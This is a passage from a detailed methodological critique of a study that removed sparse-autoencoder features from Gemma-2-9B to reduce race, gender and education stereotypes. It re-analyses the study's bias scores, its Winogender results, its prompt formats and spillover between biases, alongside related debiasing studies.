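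For gender, the scores for almost all jobs stayed the same. The exceptions were "cook", which fell by 0.59 bits, and "CEO" and "supervisor", which each fell by 0.54. These three jobs account for nearly all of the 6.1% improvement. A score falls by 0.54 bits when one of eight identical answers flips. In the figures Zhao and colleagues used, women hold 38% of jobs as cooks, 39% as chief executives and 44% as supervisors. Under greedy decoding, an answer flips only if the ablation makes the other label the most likely one, which is easier where the model's preference was already weak. That preference is plausibly weaker for jobs with a fairly even mix of men and women.

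Shan and Mueller suggest that gender scores barely changed because the ablated features are broad markers of gender and aren't tied to particular professions. But if the model relied on a broad marker for every job, removing it should change the answers for many jobs. At least two other explanations fit the result equally well. The features may contribute little to gender stereotyping on this task, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere and use that instead.

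### What the ablations cost in fluency

The researchers also checked the quality of the output, since a debiased model is of little use if it can no longer write a clean answer. They used GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of the completed lists, meaning how poorly a language model predicts the text. Stray punctuation and broken lines raise perplexity. They also measured the share of answers that were valid labels, meaning one of the options in the prompt.

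Averaged over tasks, removing the attribution set raised perplexity by 30%, and removing the non-overlapping set raised it by 29%. Removing the correlation set raised it by 4%, and removing the intersection left it about the same. The sets that reduced race bias most therefore also raised perplexity most on average, but most of that increase came from other tasks. Removing the race features that attribution found on names raised perplexity by only 3.4%. Removing the gender features it found on professions raised perplexity by 70.5% and reduced bias by 3.5%.

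Perplexity is an awkward measure here because GPT-2 has gender stereotypes of its own, as Vig and colleagues showed. A list that pairs jobs and genders in unexpected ways could therefore score as less fluent even if its format is perfect. But gender bias on the lists changed so little that this effect probably doesn't explain the 70.5%, and messier formatting is the likelier cause.

In the race-profession category, an average of only 73.6% of the model's answers across the four sets were valid, meaning that they gave one of the four racial labels. The average was 93.4% for race and names and more than 98% for both gender categories. If the researchers counted invalid answers as errors on the name task, part of the fall in name accuracy to 0.811 could come from the model failing to give a usable answer rather than failing to recognise race. On the profession task they discarded invalid answers,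 so some of the bias scores are based on fewer than eight answers.

### A test with pronouns gave a different picture for gender

Shan and Mueller also tried their gender ablations on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues wrote the sentences for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) to test how a system decides whom a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she" knew it was too late, so "she" must be the paramedic. In the paired sentence, "she" was already dead, so "she" must be the passenger. The pronoun's gender doesn't affect the correct answer. The majority answer from crowdworkers matched the intended one for 718 of the 720 sentences.

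In 240 of the sentences, which Rudinger and colleagues call "gotchas", a gender stereotype points to the wrong person. For example, if most paramedics are men, the stereotype is misleading when "she" refers to the paramedic or "he" refers to the passenger. A model that relies on stereotypes should do worse on these sentences, and Gemma-2-9B did.

| Set removed | All 720 sentences | 240 gotchas | Gotchas with male pronouns | Gotchas with female pronouns |
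|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.785 | 0.696 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Attribution | 0.814 | 0.796 | 0.758 | 0.833 |
| Correlation | 0.813 | 0.786 | 0.735 | 0.825 |
| Intersection | 0.811 | 0.783 | 0.750 | 0.817 |
| Non-overlapping | 0.812 | 0.789 | 0.745 | 0.823 |

The baseline is close to the 79.17% that Google's *Model Page* (2024) lists for the same model, so the researchers' set-up doesn't seem to have lowered its score. After the attribution features found on professions were removed, the model got about 24 more of the gotcha sentences right, where the stereotype points to the wrong person. Its accuracy on the other gendered sentences, where the stereotype points to the correct person, works out at about 87% before ablation and 85% after. The accuracy gap between the two groups therefore shrank from about 17 percentage points to about 5. Removing each of the other three feature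 sets reduced it to 6 or 7.

This effect on gender bias is much larger than any in the profession lists, and it came from the same source task. Removing the intersection of those features left the lists slightly more biased than before, but on Winogender it worked nearly as well as attribution. The four sets differ by only about three gotcha sentences, so the result is not a good reason to prefer attribution, although Shan and Mueller present it as support for that method.

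The results probably disagree because the two tasks give the model different information to use besides the stereotype. When the model must answer "Male" or "Female" for a bare word like "nurse", it has almost nothing else to go on, so even a much weaker stereotype can still determine the answer. A Winogender sentence also contains evidence about who the pronoun refers to, and weakening the stereotype a little may be enough for that evidence to determine the answer instead.

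It's unclear how much the gain proves, because Shan and Mueller report no ablation of randomly chosen features. Without one, it's hard to rule out that any disturbance of this size would have helped. Rudinger and colleagues warn that their sentences can show that a system is biased but not that it's unbiased. The sentences also have flaws. In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found typographical errors, paired sentences whose wording before the pronoun should have matched but didn't, and only 4 of 120 templates with pronouns in the accusative ("him" or "her" as an object). They wrote a corrected and more balanced set, on which nine systems scored 10 points lower on average.

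Gautam and colleagues also checked whether a system could resolve the same pronoun correctly in both sentences of a pair. The best system did so for 51.4% of pairs, although it scored 89.0 overall. A system can do well on single sentences by favouring one of the two people, so running the pair test on the ablated Gemma would show whether ablation made it better at interpreting the sentences or only changed which person it favours.

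### Shan and Mueller's explanation

Shan and Mueller conclude that race and gender bias use different computational pathways. In their account, gender bias relies on "generalized markers" that affect all professions in the same way, and it is "more orthogonal to core model capabilities", so it can be removed cleanly. Race bias is "deeply entangled with basic demographic recognition mechanisms" and consists of stereotypes about specific occupations, so the outcome depends heavily on which features are removed.

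Shan and Mueller's race results support the claim that effects vary by job and method better than the claim that race bias is deeply entangled with recognition. If the two were deeply entangled, race bias couldn't change much without recognition changing too, but in most of the ablations it did. Removing the attribution features found on names cut the bias by a third and lowered accuracy by two points. Removing the non-overlapping features found on professions cut it by 28% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Removing one intersection of the feature sets nearly doubled the bias but left name accuracy intact. Only one of the eight race ablations seriously harmed recognition. Elsewhere in the same work, Shan and Mueller describe stereotyping and recognition as mechanistically independent for both race and gender, which fits these results better.

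The flat gender results on the profession lists are weak evidence of clean separation, since neither bias nor recognition changed much. The Winogender results are stronger evidence. Removing the gender features found on professions sharply reduced the model's reliance on stereotypes in those sentences, while its accuracy on gendered names stayed between 0.873 and 0.876. However, the 70.5% rise in perplexity suggests that these features are not separate from the model's other abilities. In their appendix, Shan and Mueller infer from this rise that stereotypes about gender and occupation are "more central" to general competence.

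There was no test like Winogender for race, so the evidence that race bias changes widely while gender bias barely changes comes only from the profession lists. Gender bias seemed much harder to shift on those lists than in sentences.

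## How much of the difference could come from the measurement

Part of the contrast between race and gender on the profession lists could come from how Shan and Mueller measured bias rather than from how Gemma-2-9B encodes it. Their published figures are detailed enough to test this. The calculations below are this report's own and, unless stated otherwise, assume that all eight answers for each profession were usable.

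### Race and gender have different scales

Shan and Mueller don't give the base of the logarithm in their formula for KL divergence, but another of their tables, where they divide each score by its theoretical maximum, shows that the scores are in bits. The race baseline goes from 0.910 to 0.455 and the gender baseline stays at 0.686, which fits maxima of 2 bits for race and 1 bit for gender. With natural logarithms, the gender baseline would have become 0.99.

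The maxima differ, so the size of the contrast depends on how it is expressed. The table compares the effects of removing the attribution features found on names.

| Fall in profession bias | Race | Gender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In bits | 0.311 | 0.042 | 7.4 |
| As a percentage of the baseline | 34.2% | 6.1% | 5.6 |
| In percentage points of the maximum | 15.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Shan and Mueller report the percentage of the baseline. Measured against the maximum, the race effect is still nearly four times as large.

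Percentages of the baseline are also misleading for increases. Gender bias started at 69% of its maximum, so it could rise by at most 46%, whereas race bias could rise by 120%. Removing the intersection nearly doubled race bias, which no ablation could have done to gender bias. But the scale doesn't explain why gender bias rose by less than one point in its worst result, when it had room to rise by 31, while race bias rose by 44.

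Dividing both results by the same maximum changes their size but not their direction, so it also cannot explain why removing attribution features lowered race bias while removing correlation features raised it.

### About three answers produced the gender result

With eight answers and two labels, a profession's gender score can take only five values.

| Split of the eight answers | 8–0 | 7–1 | 6–2 | 5–3 | 4–4 |
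|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (bits) | 1 | 0.456 | 0.189 | 0.046 | 0 |

The falls of 0.54 bits for "CEO" and "supervisor" must each come from a change from 8–0 to 7–1, since every other starting score is below 0.54. The fall of 0.59 for "cook" doesn't match any pair of values in the table, but it does match a change from unanimous answers to a 6–1 split, which would mean one of the eight answers was unusable after the ablation.

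These three changes add up to 1.68 bits, or 0.041 bits when averaged over 41 professions. The reported fall in the average was 0.042 bits. Either rounding or a fourth profession moving from 5–3 to 4–4 could explain the remaining gap. The 6.1% reduction in gender bias therefore comes from about three answers out of 328.

At least three answers changed, and possibly more, because KL divergence ignores which label the model favours. Still, three changed answers don't support Shan and Mueller's claim that gender bias works through markers that affect all professions uniformly, and they are a poor basis for ranking the methods. The best and worst of the eight gender ablations differ by 0.055 bits on average, or 2.3 bits in total, which is equivalent to about four splits changing from 8–0 to 7–1.

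The race results involve many more changed answers. One changed answer can alter a profession's race score by at most 0.54 bits, so the 34.2% fall required at least 24 changed answers. The rise after removing the correlation features found on names required at least 17, and the rise after removing the intersection required at least 66.

However, gender answers may have been harder to change in the first place. A profession without unanimous gender answers can score at most 0.456, so an average of 0.686 requires unanimous answers for at least 18 of the 41 professions. Under greedy decoding, an ablation could cut the probability of "Female" for "nurse" from 99% to 51% without changing that profession's score.

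The race baseline was only 46% of its maximum, and the model's answers for many jobs already varied with the other words in the list. If the model's preferences for those jobs were weaker, the same disturbance would change more race answers than gender answers. This would produce the observed difference even if the model stored both biases in the same way.

Recording the probability of each label would test this explanation. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) similarly measured the log-likelihood of the stereotyped word in GPT-2 Small before and after switching off, one at a time, neurons that were most active on stereotyped sentences. The effect was minimal, but the measure could detect changes too small to change the model's preferred word. Shan and Mueller already calculate gradients of the answer's logit to select features, so they could report label probabilities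 with little extra work.

### Unbiased answers would still score above zero

A model that ignores the profession and picks each of the four racial labels with equal probability has a true bias of zero. But eight of its answers will include exactly two of each label only 3.8% of the time. Any other split scores above zero, so the model's average score will be positive.

Averaging the score over every possible set of eight independent answers gives an expected value of 0.32 bits for four labels and 0.10 bits for two. A standard approximation gives similar results. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the expected KL divergence between a sample of $N$ answers and the distribution it came from. For $K$ labels, converted to bits, it is

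$$E[KL] \approx \frac{K-1}{2N\ln 2}$$

With eight answers, this approximation gives 0.27 bits for race and 0.09 for gender. The exact values are a little higher because the approximation is meant for large samples.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, describe the same problem in measures of how much a model's accuracy or error rate differs between groups. They show that common measures exaggerate these differences, especially when some groups are small, and warn that this can distort comparisons between dimensions such as race and gender. For the variance between groups, the expected excess equals the average sampling variance, so one can estimate and subtract it. In their example with a well-known income dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after the correction.

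But subtracting 0.32 from every race score would be wrong. If a model always answers "Hispanic" for "janitor", eight answers measure its bias exactly and there is no excess to remove. The excess is largest when the model's choices are close to even, so it matters most for low scores.

This floor doesn't help explain the contrast in the label-last format. The race and gender baselines were each 0.59 bits above their expected chance scores. Removing the attribution features found on names took race bias about 53% of the way down to its chance score, and gender bias about 7%. That contrast is larger than the one in Shan and Mueller's percentages.

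### Reversing the prompt removed most of the race bias

The floor matters much more in the label-first format ("White - Jack"). The next table converts Shan and Mueller's normalised baselines, all measured without ablation, back to bits.

| Model | Format | Gender (bits) | Race (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from chance | Either | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Label-last | 0.115 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Label-last | 0.686 | 0.910 |
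| Gemma-2-9B | Label-first | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Label-last | 0.761 | 1.334 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Label-first | 0.131 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Label-last | 0.768 | 1.080 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Label-first | 0.483 | 0.342 |

Moving the label to the front cut Gemma-2-9B's race score by 67%, about twice as much as the best ablation did, and cut its gender score by 34%. The same change lowered Llama 3.3 70B's race score from 1.080 to 0.342. A bias score from these lists therefore depends on the prompt format as well as the model.

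Gemma-2-9B's label-first race score of 0.296 bits is slightly below the chance value of 0.32. If the model had picked racial labels at random, its average over 41 professions would typically fall within about 0.04 bits of 0.32, so its answers are indistinguishable from random ones on this measure. It could still assign races when given names, labelling 88.2% of them correctly in this format.

Shan and Mueller found that every race ablation in the label-first format raised race bias and lowered name accuracy. They conclude that racial associations are more deeply entangled with the model's ability to make predictions, and so are harder to remove without other damage. But the race bias score started at the chance level, so it could hardly fall. Anything that made the model's labels less even, including damage unrelated to stereotypes, would raise it.

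The gender results in this format fit the same explanation. Gender bias started well above its chance level, and removing attribution or correlation features consistently reduced it, though name accuracy also fell somewhat. Removing one set of non-overlapping features cut gender bias by 17.3%.

Another problem is that Shan and Mueller ablated features at the last token before the dash, which in this format is the label itself. The model has already chosen that label by then, so the ablation can't change it, though it can change the word after the dash and the labels on later lines. Their attribution scores also estimate each feature's effect on the word after the dash, so a high-scoring feature might help the model copy "Jack" from the prompt and have no role in choosing "White".

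After the researchers removed the race features that attribution found on names, the perplexity of label-first lists fell by about half. Shan and Mueller suggest that the removed features had been suppressing stereotypes. The model may instead have started to repeat the same label. A list with "White" on every line is easy to predict, which lowers perplexity, and uneven, which raises the bias score. Counting how often each label appears after ablation would show which explanation is right.

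The fall in name accuracy is better evidence for entanglement, because the sampling floor can't produce it. The ablations may have damaged the model's ability to recognise race, or they may have disrupted the lists more generally, since they act at the point where the model is about to copy the next name.

Shan and Mueller list the two formats among their contributions, as evidence that their conclusions hold when the task is framed differently. But in their appendix, they call the label-first patterns "fundamentally inverted", which describes the race results more accurately.

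A single divergence score can also combine two kinds of bias, a general preference for one label and stereotypes about particular jobs. In the label-last format, Llama 3.1 8B answered "White" for 64.8% of professions and "Black" for 5.0%. A model that used those overall proportions for every job would still have a true divergence of 0.59 bits. The equivalent figure for Gemma-2-9B, whose labels were nearly even overall, is 0.02 bits. Much of Llama's score of 1.334 could therefore reflect a general preference for one label, which may need a different remedy from a stereotype that janitors are Hispanic.

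### The smaller Gemma model seems to reverse the result

In Gemma-2-2B, removing attribution features cut gender bias by about 24% and race bias by only 2.5–3.9%. At face value, this is the opposite of the result in the larger model. Shan and Mueller treat the gender result as a replication and as a sign that gender bias remains fairly separate from core abilities in smaller models too.

The percentages are misleading because the baselines are so different. The gender score started at 0.115 bits, so its 24% fall was 0.028 bits. The race score started at 0.550 bits and fell by 0.014–0.021 bits. All of these changes are tiny, and most of the apparent difference comes from dividing the gender fall by a much smaller baseline.

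The gender baseline is also too low to show that the model had stereotypes about jobs. Answering by coin toss would score 0.10 bits on average, with a typical variation of about 0.02 across 41 professions. The model answered "Male" 61.3% of the time, and answering "Male" at that rate regardless of the job would score about 0.13, slightly more than the model did. A measured reduction from the baseline could easily be noise.

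The race result is also hard to interpret because this model recognises race so poorly. Race bias changed in the same direction as in the larger model, with attribution lowering it and correlation sometimes raising it, but the largest increase was 8%, or only 0.044 bits. The smaller model can't be used for a label-first comparison either, because it always wrote the word before the label, regardless of the instructions.

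### Missing answers may explain some of the increases

Only 73.6% of race-profession answers were valid after ablation, so each profession had an average of about six usable answers instead of eight. This raises the race score expected by chance from 0.32 to 0.44 bits. A profession with only one usable answer scores the full 2 bits, because a single answer counts as complete agreement.

Missing answers are most likely to matter for the two ablations that made race bias worse. Averaged over all tasks, removing correlation features changed the number of usable answers by more than 25% for 16.1% of professions, close to the 21.0% for the intersection.

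As an extreme case, suppose all those professions started at the average race score of 0.910 and ended with a single answer. Each score would rise by 1.09 bits, which would add 0.18 bits to the overall average after the correlation ablation and 0.23 bits after the intersection ablation. The actual rises, using features found on names, were 0.215 and 0.874 bits.

In the worst case, missing answers could account for most of the rise after correlation, but only about a quarter of the rise after the intersection. The rates of missing answers for these ablations may differ from the averages. Missing answers probably didn't cause the 34.2% fall after attribution, since they usually raise the score. The fall after attribution and the sharp rise after the intersection are therefore the most reliable race results in the label-last format, and the rise after correlation is less certain.

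### Nobody knows what random features would do

Neither the profession lists nor the Winogender test has a control that removes randomly chosen features. A good control would remove the same number of features from each layer, draw them at random from the features active on the same words, and repeat the draw many times. The spread of the results would also give the experiment an error bar, which greedy decoding on a single fixed set of lists doesn't provide.

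Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, ran such a control on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP had to identify people's professions from photographs. The researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how strongly its answers were associated with gender. They excluded any group with fewer than 20 images in a profession from their statistical tests.

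Neutralising four selected attention heads lowered the gender score from 0.381 to 0.362. When the researchers instead neutralised four random heads from the same layers, repeating the draw ten times, the score averaged 0.381 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The selected heads reduced bias by only 5%, less than the 6.1% for gender in Gemma, but this was well outside the variation among the random draws. However, Yasser and colleagues used the same bias score to set the thresholds for selecting heads, which gave the selected heads an advantage over the random ones.

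Removing random features as a control would be especially useful for race in Gemma, where weak preferences could make the answers easy to disturb. If this moved the race score by 0.3 bits in either direction, the opposite results for attribution and correlation would be little evidence of how the model stores race bias. Shan and Mueller's interpretation would be much stronger if the score stayed nearly unchanged.

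The SAE also needs a baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with partly random components scored 0.73 on a test of whether features allow precise edits to a model's behaviour, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A successful ablation is therefore weak evidence that the SAE's features are the units the model uses.

The direction of a change is weak evidence too, because in one study ablating features linked to stereotypes reduced bias only roughly half the time. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) ablated, one at a time, features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. With the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, 58.1% of ablations reduced bias. With three other sets of SAEs, the share ranged from 43.4%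 to 62.5%.

The central result, the contrast between race and gender, has yet to be tested by ablation in Llama. Shan and Mueller compared baseline scores for Llama but did no ablations, because the available SAEs gave attribution scores of zero or close to it. Tumurchuluun and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting features by differences in activity. With one set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, they got measurable effects, and the average reduction was larger than in Gemma. Some of the change may come from reconstruction error, because they also replaced the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction of it. Their six social categories include gender identity but not race.

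## Why a method that helps one kind of bias can worsen another

Shan and Mueller also asked Gemma-2-9B to match each of the 41 professions with a level of education: High school, Associate (a two-year US college degree), Bachelor, Master or Doctoral. A lower score means a closer match to the actual workforce. Removing attribution features, which had lowered race bias, made the education score much worse, while removing correlation features, which had raised race bias, improved it.

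The table shows how much the education score changed from its baseline of 1.692 bits for each task Shan and Mueller used to find the features.

| Set removed | Found on education | Found on race (professions) | Found on gender (professions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +75.5% | +19.3% | +33.9% |
| Correlation | −30.7% | −7.5% | −2.5% |
| Intersection | −5.4% | −4.6% | −0.9% |
| Non-overlapping | +69.7% | +73.0% | +33.9% |

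The direction of the change depended on the method used to select features, not on the source task. Removing the non-overlapping features found on race and professions cut race bias by 28.2% but worsened education bias, raising the education score from 1.692 to 2.927 bits, almost as much as removing the attribution features found on education itself did.

Removing correlation features has so far helped in only one model and one prompt format. In the label-first format, removing the education features raised the education score. In Gemma-2-2B, every method raised that score by 1.7–2.7%.

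### Prior collapse

Shan and Mueller attribute the rise after attribution ablation to prior collapse, in which the model gives one common answer whatever the job. Before the ablation, the model answered "Bachelor" for teachers 75% of the time and "Master" 25%. Afterwards it always answered "Bachelor". For counselors, its answers went from 25% "Bachelor" and 75% "Master" to 86% "Bachelor" and 14% "High school".

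A simplified model shows how removing features could do this. Suppose the model's score for each label is the sum of a general leaning, which is the same for every job, and evidence from the job itself:

$$\text{score}(\text{label}, \text{job}) = \text{leaning}(\text{label}) + \text{evidence}(\text{label}, \text{job})$$

Removing the attribution features at the word "teacher" may remove much of the evidence about the job, because these features have the largest estimated effects on the label. The model's general leaning would then decide the answer. If "Bachelor" leads "Master" by only 0.5 in log-odds, its probability is 62% in a choice between the two, but greedy decoding would pick it every time.

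The same loss of evidence could lower the race score, which falls when the eight answers for a job vary more. Gemma-2-9B's racial labels were nearly even overall, so the model may lean only weakly towards any one race. Without evidence from the job, the four labels would be nearly tied, and the other words in the list could decide each answer. One mechanism could therefore make the racial labels more varied and the education labels more uniform. Nobody has tested this, but a simple check would be to replace the job with a meaningless word and record the probability of each label.

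It's less clear why the model settled on "Bachelor". Shan and Mueller suggest that it defaulted to the most frequent education level in its training data, but they did not measure those frequencies. Before ablation, its most common answer across all professions was "Associate", at 40.5%, compared with 31.1% for "Bachelor", so a model defaulting to its usual answer for this task should have chosen "Associate". "Bachelor" is also the middle of the five options in the prompt, so the model might choose it when it has little information. Shuffling the options would test this explanation.

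There is little evidence that the collapse affected every job. Shan and Mueller describe it for teachers, counselors and developers, all jobs that many graduates hold. They don't report what the model answered for janitors or cooks, or how often it chose each label overall after the ablation.

### Ignoring the job helps one score and hurts the other

For race and gender, the reference is an even split for every job, so a model can get a perfect score by ignoring the job and spreading its answers evenly. For education, the reference differs by job, so a model that ignores the job will usually score badly. An ablation that makes the model ignore the job could therefore improve its race score and worsen its education score, even if the model stored both kinds of association in the same way.

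Shan and Mueller's attribution method selects the features that matter most to the model's answer. When the answer should depend on the job, removing those features is likely to do harm. This weakens their conclusion that the reversal reflects differences in how the model encodes each bias.

Scoring the same answers against both references shows how much the choice matters. The scores below use the Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2009, *Educational attainment for workers 25 years and older by detailed occupation*, which covers the jobs that Shan and Mueller discuss. The scores are approximate because Shan and Mueller used a more recent edition. People with some college but no degree are counted as "High school", and the model's other answers for developers are assumed to be "Bachelor".

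| Job and set removed | Answers before | Answers after | Score against workforce (bits) | Score against even split (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, attribution | 75% Bachelor, 25% Master | 100% Bachelor | 0.30 → 1.09 | 1.51 → 2.32 |
| Counselor, attribution | 25% Bachelor, 75% Master | 86% Bachelor, 14% High school | 0.53 → 1.46 | 1.51 → 1.73 |
| Developer, attribution | 88% Bachelor, 12% Master | 100% Bachelor | 0.56 → 1.00 | 1.78 → 2.32 |
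| Teacher, correlation | 75% Bachelor, 25% Master | 12% High school, 38% Bachelor, 50% Master | 0.30 → 0.20 | 1.51 → 0.92 |
| Lawyer, correlation | 100% Doctoral | 29% Bachelor, 29% Master, 43% Doctoral | 0.05 → 1.98 | 2.32 → 0.77 |

Removing attribution features worsened the score for all three jobs under both references, so the reference alone can't explain the reversal for these jobs. The model's education answers became more uniform, while its racial labels for many jobs became more varied.

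For lawyers, the change after correlation ablation looks like a large improvement when compared with an even split, but it is a large error when compared with the workforce, because 96.5% of lawyers in the 2009 figures had a doctoral or professional degree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012) also lists this as the level of education that lawyers typically need to enter the job. The model had been right about lawyers every time before the ablation, but was wrong more than half the time afterwards.

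Shan and Mueller write in their main text that the lawyer answers became more concentrated on "PhD" after correlation ablation, but in their appendix they write that the answers spread out from 100% "Doctoral", as in the table. The appendix is probably right, because answers that start at 100% can't become more concentrated. In the appendix, they also describe the CEO answers as becoming less concentrated, although the largest share rose from 62% for "Doctoral" to 75% for "Master". The CEO answers did move closer to the workforce, but only 18.8% of chief executives in the 2009 figures had a master's degree as their highest qualification.

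Even the small improvement for teachers depends on how the researchers combined the Bureau's seven education levels into five, which they don't explain. If people with some college but no degree count as "Associate" instead of "High school", the score for teachers rises from 0.30 to 0.58 bits, because the model gave one "High school" answer and almost no teachers would then be in that category.

### A lower education score doesn't always mean less bias

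Shan and Mueller describe the task as predicting the education that a job requires, but they score it against the education that workers have. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measures of education and training*, workers may have more education than their job requires because of underemployment, personal choice or a general rise in qualifications over time. For example, the Bureau gives an associate's degree as the typical entry requirement for paralegals, who are not among the 41 professions. In the 2009 figures, however, 34.4% of paralegals had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and only 19.2% had an associate's. A model that always answered "Associate" for paralegals would match the official requirement and still score 2.4 bits.

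The prompt also requires the model to pick one label for each word, but doesn't require its answers to match the spread of education in the workforce. "Bachelor" is the best single answer for an accountant, since 56.3% of accountants and auditors had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification in 2009. Giving that answer all eight times scores 0.83 bits. A model that sometimes answered "Master" or "Associate" could score lower, even though those answers are less typical of the job.

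This may partly explain why removing correlation features helped. If the ablation made the model's answers more varied, they could have moved closer to the actual mix of education levels in many jobs without the model gaining any information about those jobs. The change for lawyers fits this explanation, because their education levels are so uniform that more variety can only make the answers less accurate. Testing it would require comparing the model's most frequent answer for each job with the most common education level in that job, before and after ablation.

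### A few answers could dominate the average

An education score can also be extremely large. If the model gives the same label every time, its score is $\log_2(1/R)$, where $R$ is the share of workers in the job with that level of education. With the 2009 figures, always answering "Bachelor" would score 0.8 bits for editors, 2.5 for farmers and 7.2 for physicians. If nobody in the job has that level of education, the score is infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by replacing the zero with a tiny number.

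One figure in Shan and Mueller's results suggests that this happened. They report increases for education of up to 39.9 "units" in individual cases. They don't define the unit, but race and gender scores can't rise by more than 2 bits and 1 bit respectively, so the figure almost certainly comes from an education score. If the unit is bits, it matches a share of one in a trillion, since $\log_2(10^{12})$ is 39.86. No workforce survey could measure a share that small, so it is probably a stand-in for zero. In the 2009 table, 0.0% of lawyers and 0.0% of physicians have an associate's degree as their highest qualification. A model that always answered "Associate" for either job could produce a score of this size.

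Removing the education attribution features raised the average over 41 professions by 1.28 bits. One job with an increase of 39.9 bits would raise that average by 0.97 bits. Shan and Mueller don't report which ablation or job produced the extreme value, so we can't tell whether one job caused three quarters of their headline result.

A few extreme answers could also explain the improvement. With the same stand-in for zero, one impossible answer out of eight adds about 4.6 bits to a job's score. The 30.7% fall after correlation ablation amounts to 21.3 bits across all the jobs, so removing about five such answers could account for it. Education scores for each profession, like those Shan and Mueller published for race and gender, would show whether the averages depend on a few extreme cases. The median would also be a safer summary than the mean.

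### Spillover from education to race and gender

Spillover is a change in one kind of bias caused by an intervention aimed at another. Shan and Mueller measured it by removing the features they had found on education and then testing the model's answers about gender and race.

| Education features removed | Change in gender bias | Change in race bias |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | −9.8% | −9.8% |
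| Correlation | −4.4% | +3.0% |
| Intersection | −5.0% | −1.9% |
| Non-overlapping | −10.5% | −9.6% |

Shan and Mueller emphasise the correlation result, in which education and gender bias fell while race bias rose, and take it as evidence of complex interactions between the biases. But with only eight answers per job, about three changed answers could account for the fall in gender bias, and two or three for the rise in race bias. Changes this small aren't enough evidence that the three biases interact.

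More surprisingly, removing the features that attribution found on a task that never mentioned gender lowered gender bias by 9.8%, and removing the non-overlapping set lowered it by 10.5%. The best of the eight ablations using gender features lowered it by only 7.0%. The difference is small in absolute terms, since the 10.5% fall could come from six changed answers, but it suggests that the features with the largest attribution scores are not specific to one kind of bias.

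The removed features might help the model attach any kind of label to a job. Answers about gender, race and education would then depend on the same features, even if the model represented the three subjects separately. Alternatively, removing about 2,100 strongly active features might disrupt how the model processes the job and make all its answers less predictable. Removing random features as a control would help distinguish these explanations.

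The most useful test of the contrast between race and gender would be to remove race features and measure gender bias, then do the reverse. Shan and Mueller don't report either measurement, nor do they report how many features the race, gender and education sets share, which they could count without running the model again.

### Spillover with other debiasing methods

Other researchers have found spillover with very different methods. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four debiasing techniques on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One technique added instructions to the prompt, and another, BiasEdit, changed some of the model's weights. The other two subtracted a bias direction from the model's activity, one at the second-to-last layer and the other at the last five layers. The researchers aimed each technique at gender, race,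 religion or profession bias in turn, then measured bias in all four categories.

They used StereoSet, a test that gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. The stereotype score ($SS$) is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more probable than the contradicting one, so 50 is ideal. The language score ($LMS$) is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of these two to the unrelated continuation. The main results combine both:

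$$ICAT = LMS \times \frac{\min(SS,\ 100 - SS)}{50}$$

The combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in 33 of 160 experiments, or 20.6%. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements of untargeted biases. When race was the target, the average score fell 1.70 points for race and 3.20 points for profession.

The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so these figures don't show that stereotyping increased in 31.5% of cases. Suppose a model starts with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, which gives a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers these to 80 and 58, the combined score drops to 67.2 even though the model is less biased. The language score fell on average in seven of the ten models, so some of the apparent spillover may be lost coherence rather than increased bias. One of the two percentages counts improvements and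 the other counts harm, so a fair comparison would also include how often each technique harmed its own target.

Small samples are another problem. After filtering, the test had 976 examples for race but only 242 for gender and 78 for religion, so a single changed preference moves the religion score by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues found the largest spillovers, good and bad, in religion, and acknowledge that the small sample may have exaggerated them.

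The researchers propose that models learn race, gender and other social categories as overlapping directions. If so, removing one direction would remove part of another. For two directions at an angle $\theta$, subtracting the first removes a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the second's squared length. With a cosine of 0.3, removing the gender direction would remove 9% of the race direction's squared length. The researchers had already computed a direction for each bias, so they could have checked whether pairs with larger overlaps produced more spillover, but they don't report the angles. They also computed the directions from the final layer but subtracted them at earlier layers, where the same direction may not represent the same thing.

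### Training against gender bias improved race

Reducing one kind of bias can also reduce others. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to give less biased answers about gender and then tested them on other social categories. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

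The questions came from BBQ, a test with two versions of each situation. In one situation, parents must choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the question is which of them is good at the job. The ambiguous version gives no relevant information, so the correct answer is "Not answerable". The other version says that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the correct answer is the male teacher. The table shows the change in accuracy on ambiguous questions, in percentage points.

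| Category tested | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (questions not used in training) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race and ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
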